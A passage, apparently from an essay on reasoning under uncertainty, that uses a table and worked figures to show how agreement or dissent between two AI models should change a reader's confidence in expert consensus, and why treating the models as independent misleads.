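| The same, but they share one answer only half the time | 95% | 64% |
| The same, but they judge separately | 96% | 64% |
| The same, but each also dissents on 20% of the questions the experts get right | 94% | 86% |
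| They judge separately, and one dissents on 80% of the experts' mistakes, the other on 10% | 98% | 37% if the stronger model dissents, 96% if the weaker one does |

Treating two models like those in the fourth row as independent opinions would give badly wrong answers in both columns. Each model is right 89.5% of the time on its own. Someone who multiplied the odds on that basis would be 99.8% confident if both agreed, and would stay at 90% if they split because the two verdicts would cancel out. But the verdicts shouldn't cancel out, because dissent from such a model is much stronger evidence than agreement.

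Whether the two models share their answers matters less than how many of the experts' mistakes a model catches and, when the models disagree, how often it raises a false alarm. After two agreements, her confidence is 93% if the second model is a copy of the first and 96% if it judges separately. The last row shows that it can also matter which model dissents. When the weaker one does, she should still end up more confident than she began, because the stronger model's agreement outweighs the dissent.

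Tracing could change any of these figures for a particular claim. If the dissenting model relied on a retracted paper, she should ignore its dissent, and if it found a large trial that the experts hadn't seen, she should give the dissent more weight than its record suggests. Without such information she needs the models' rates, which are hardest to measure for mistakes that the whole profession is making now. By the time someone discovers those mistakes, a newer model may have learned about them from its training text.
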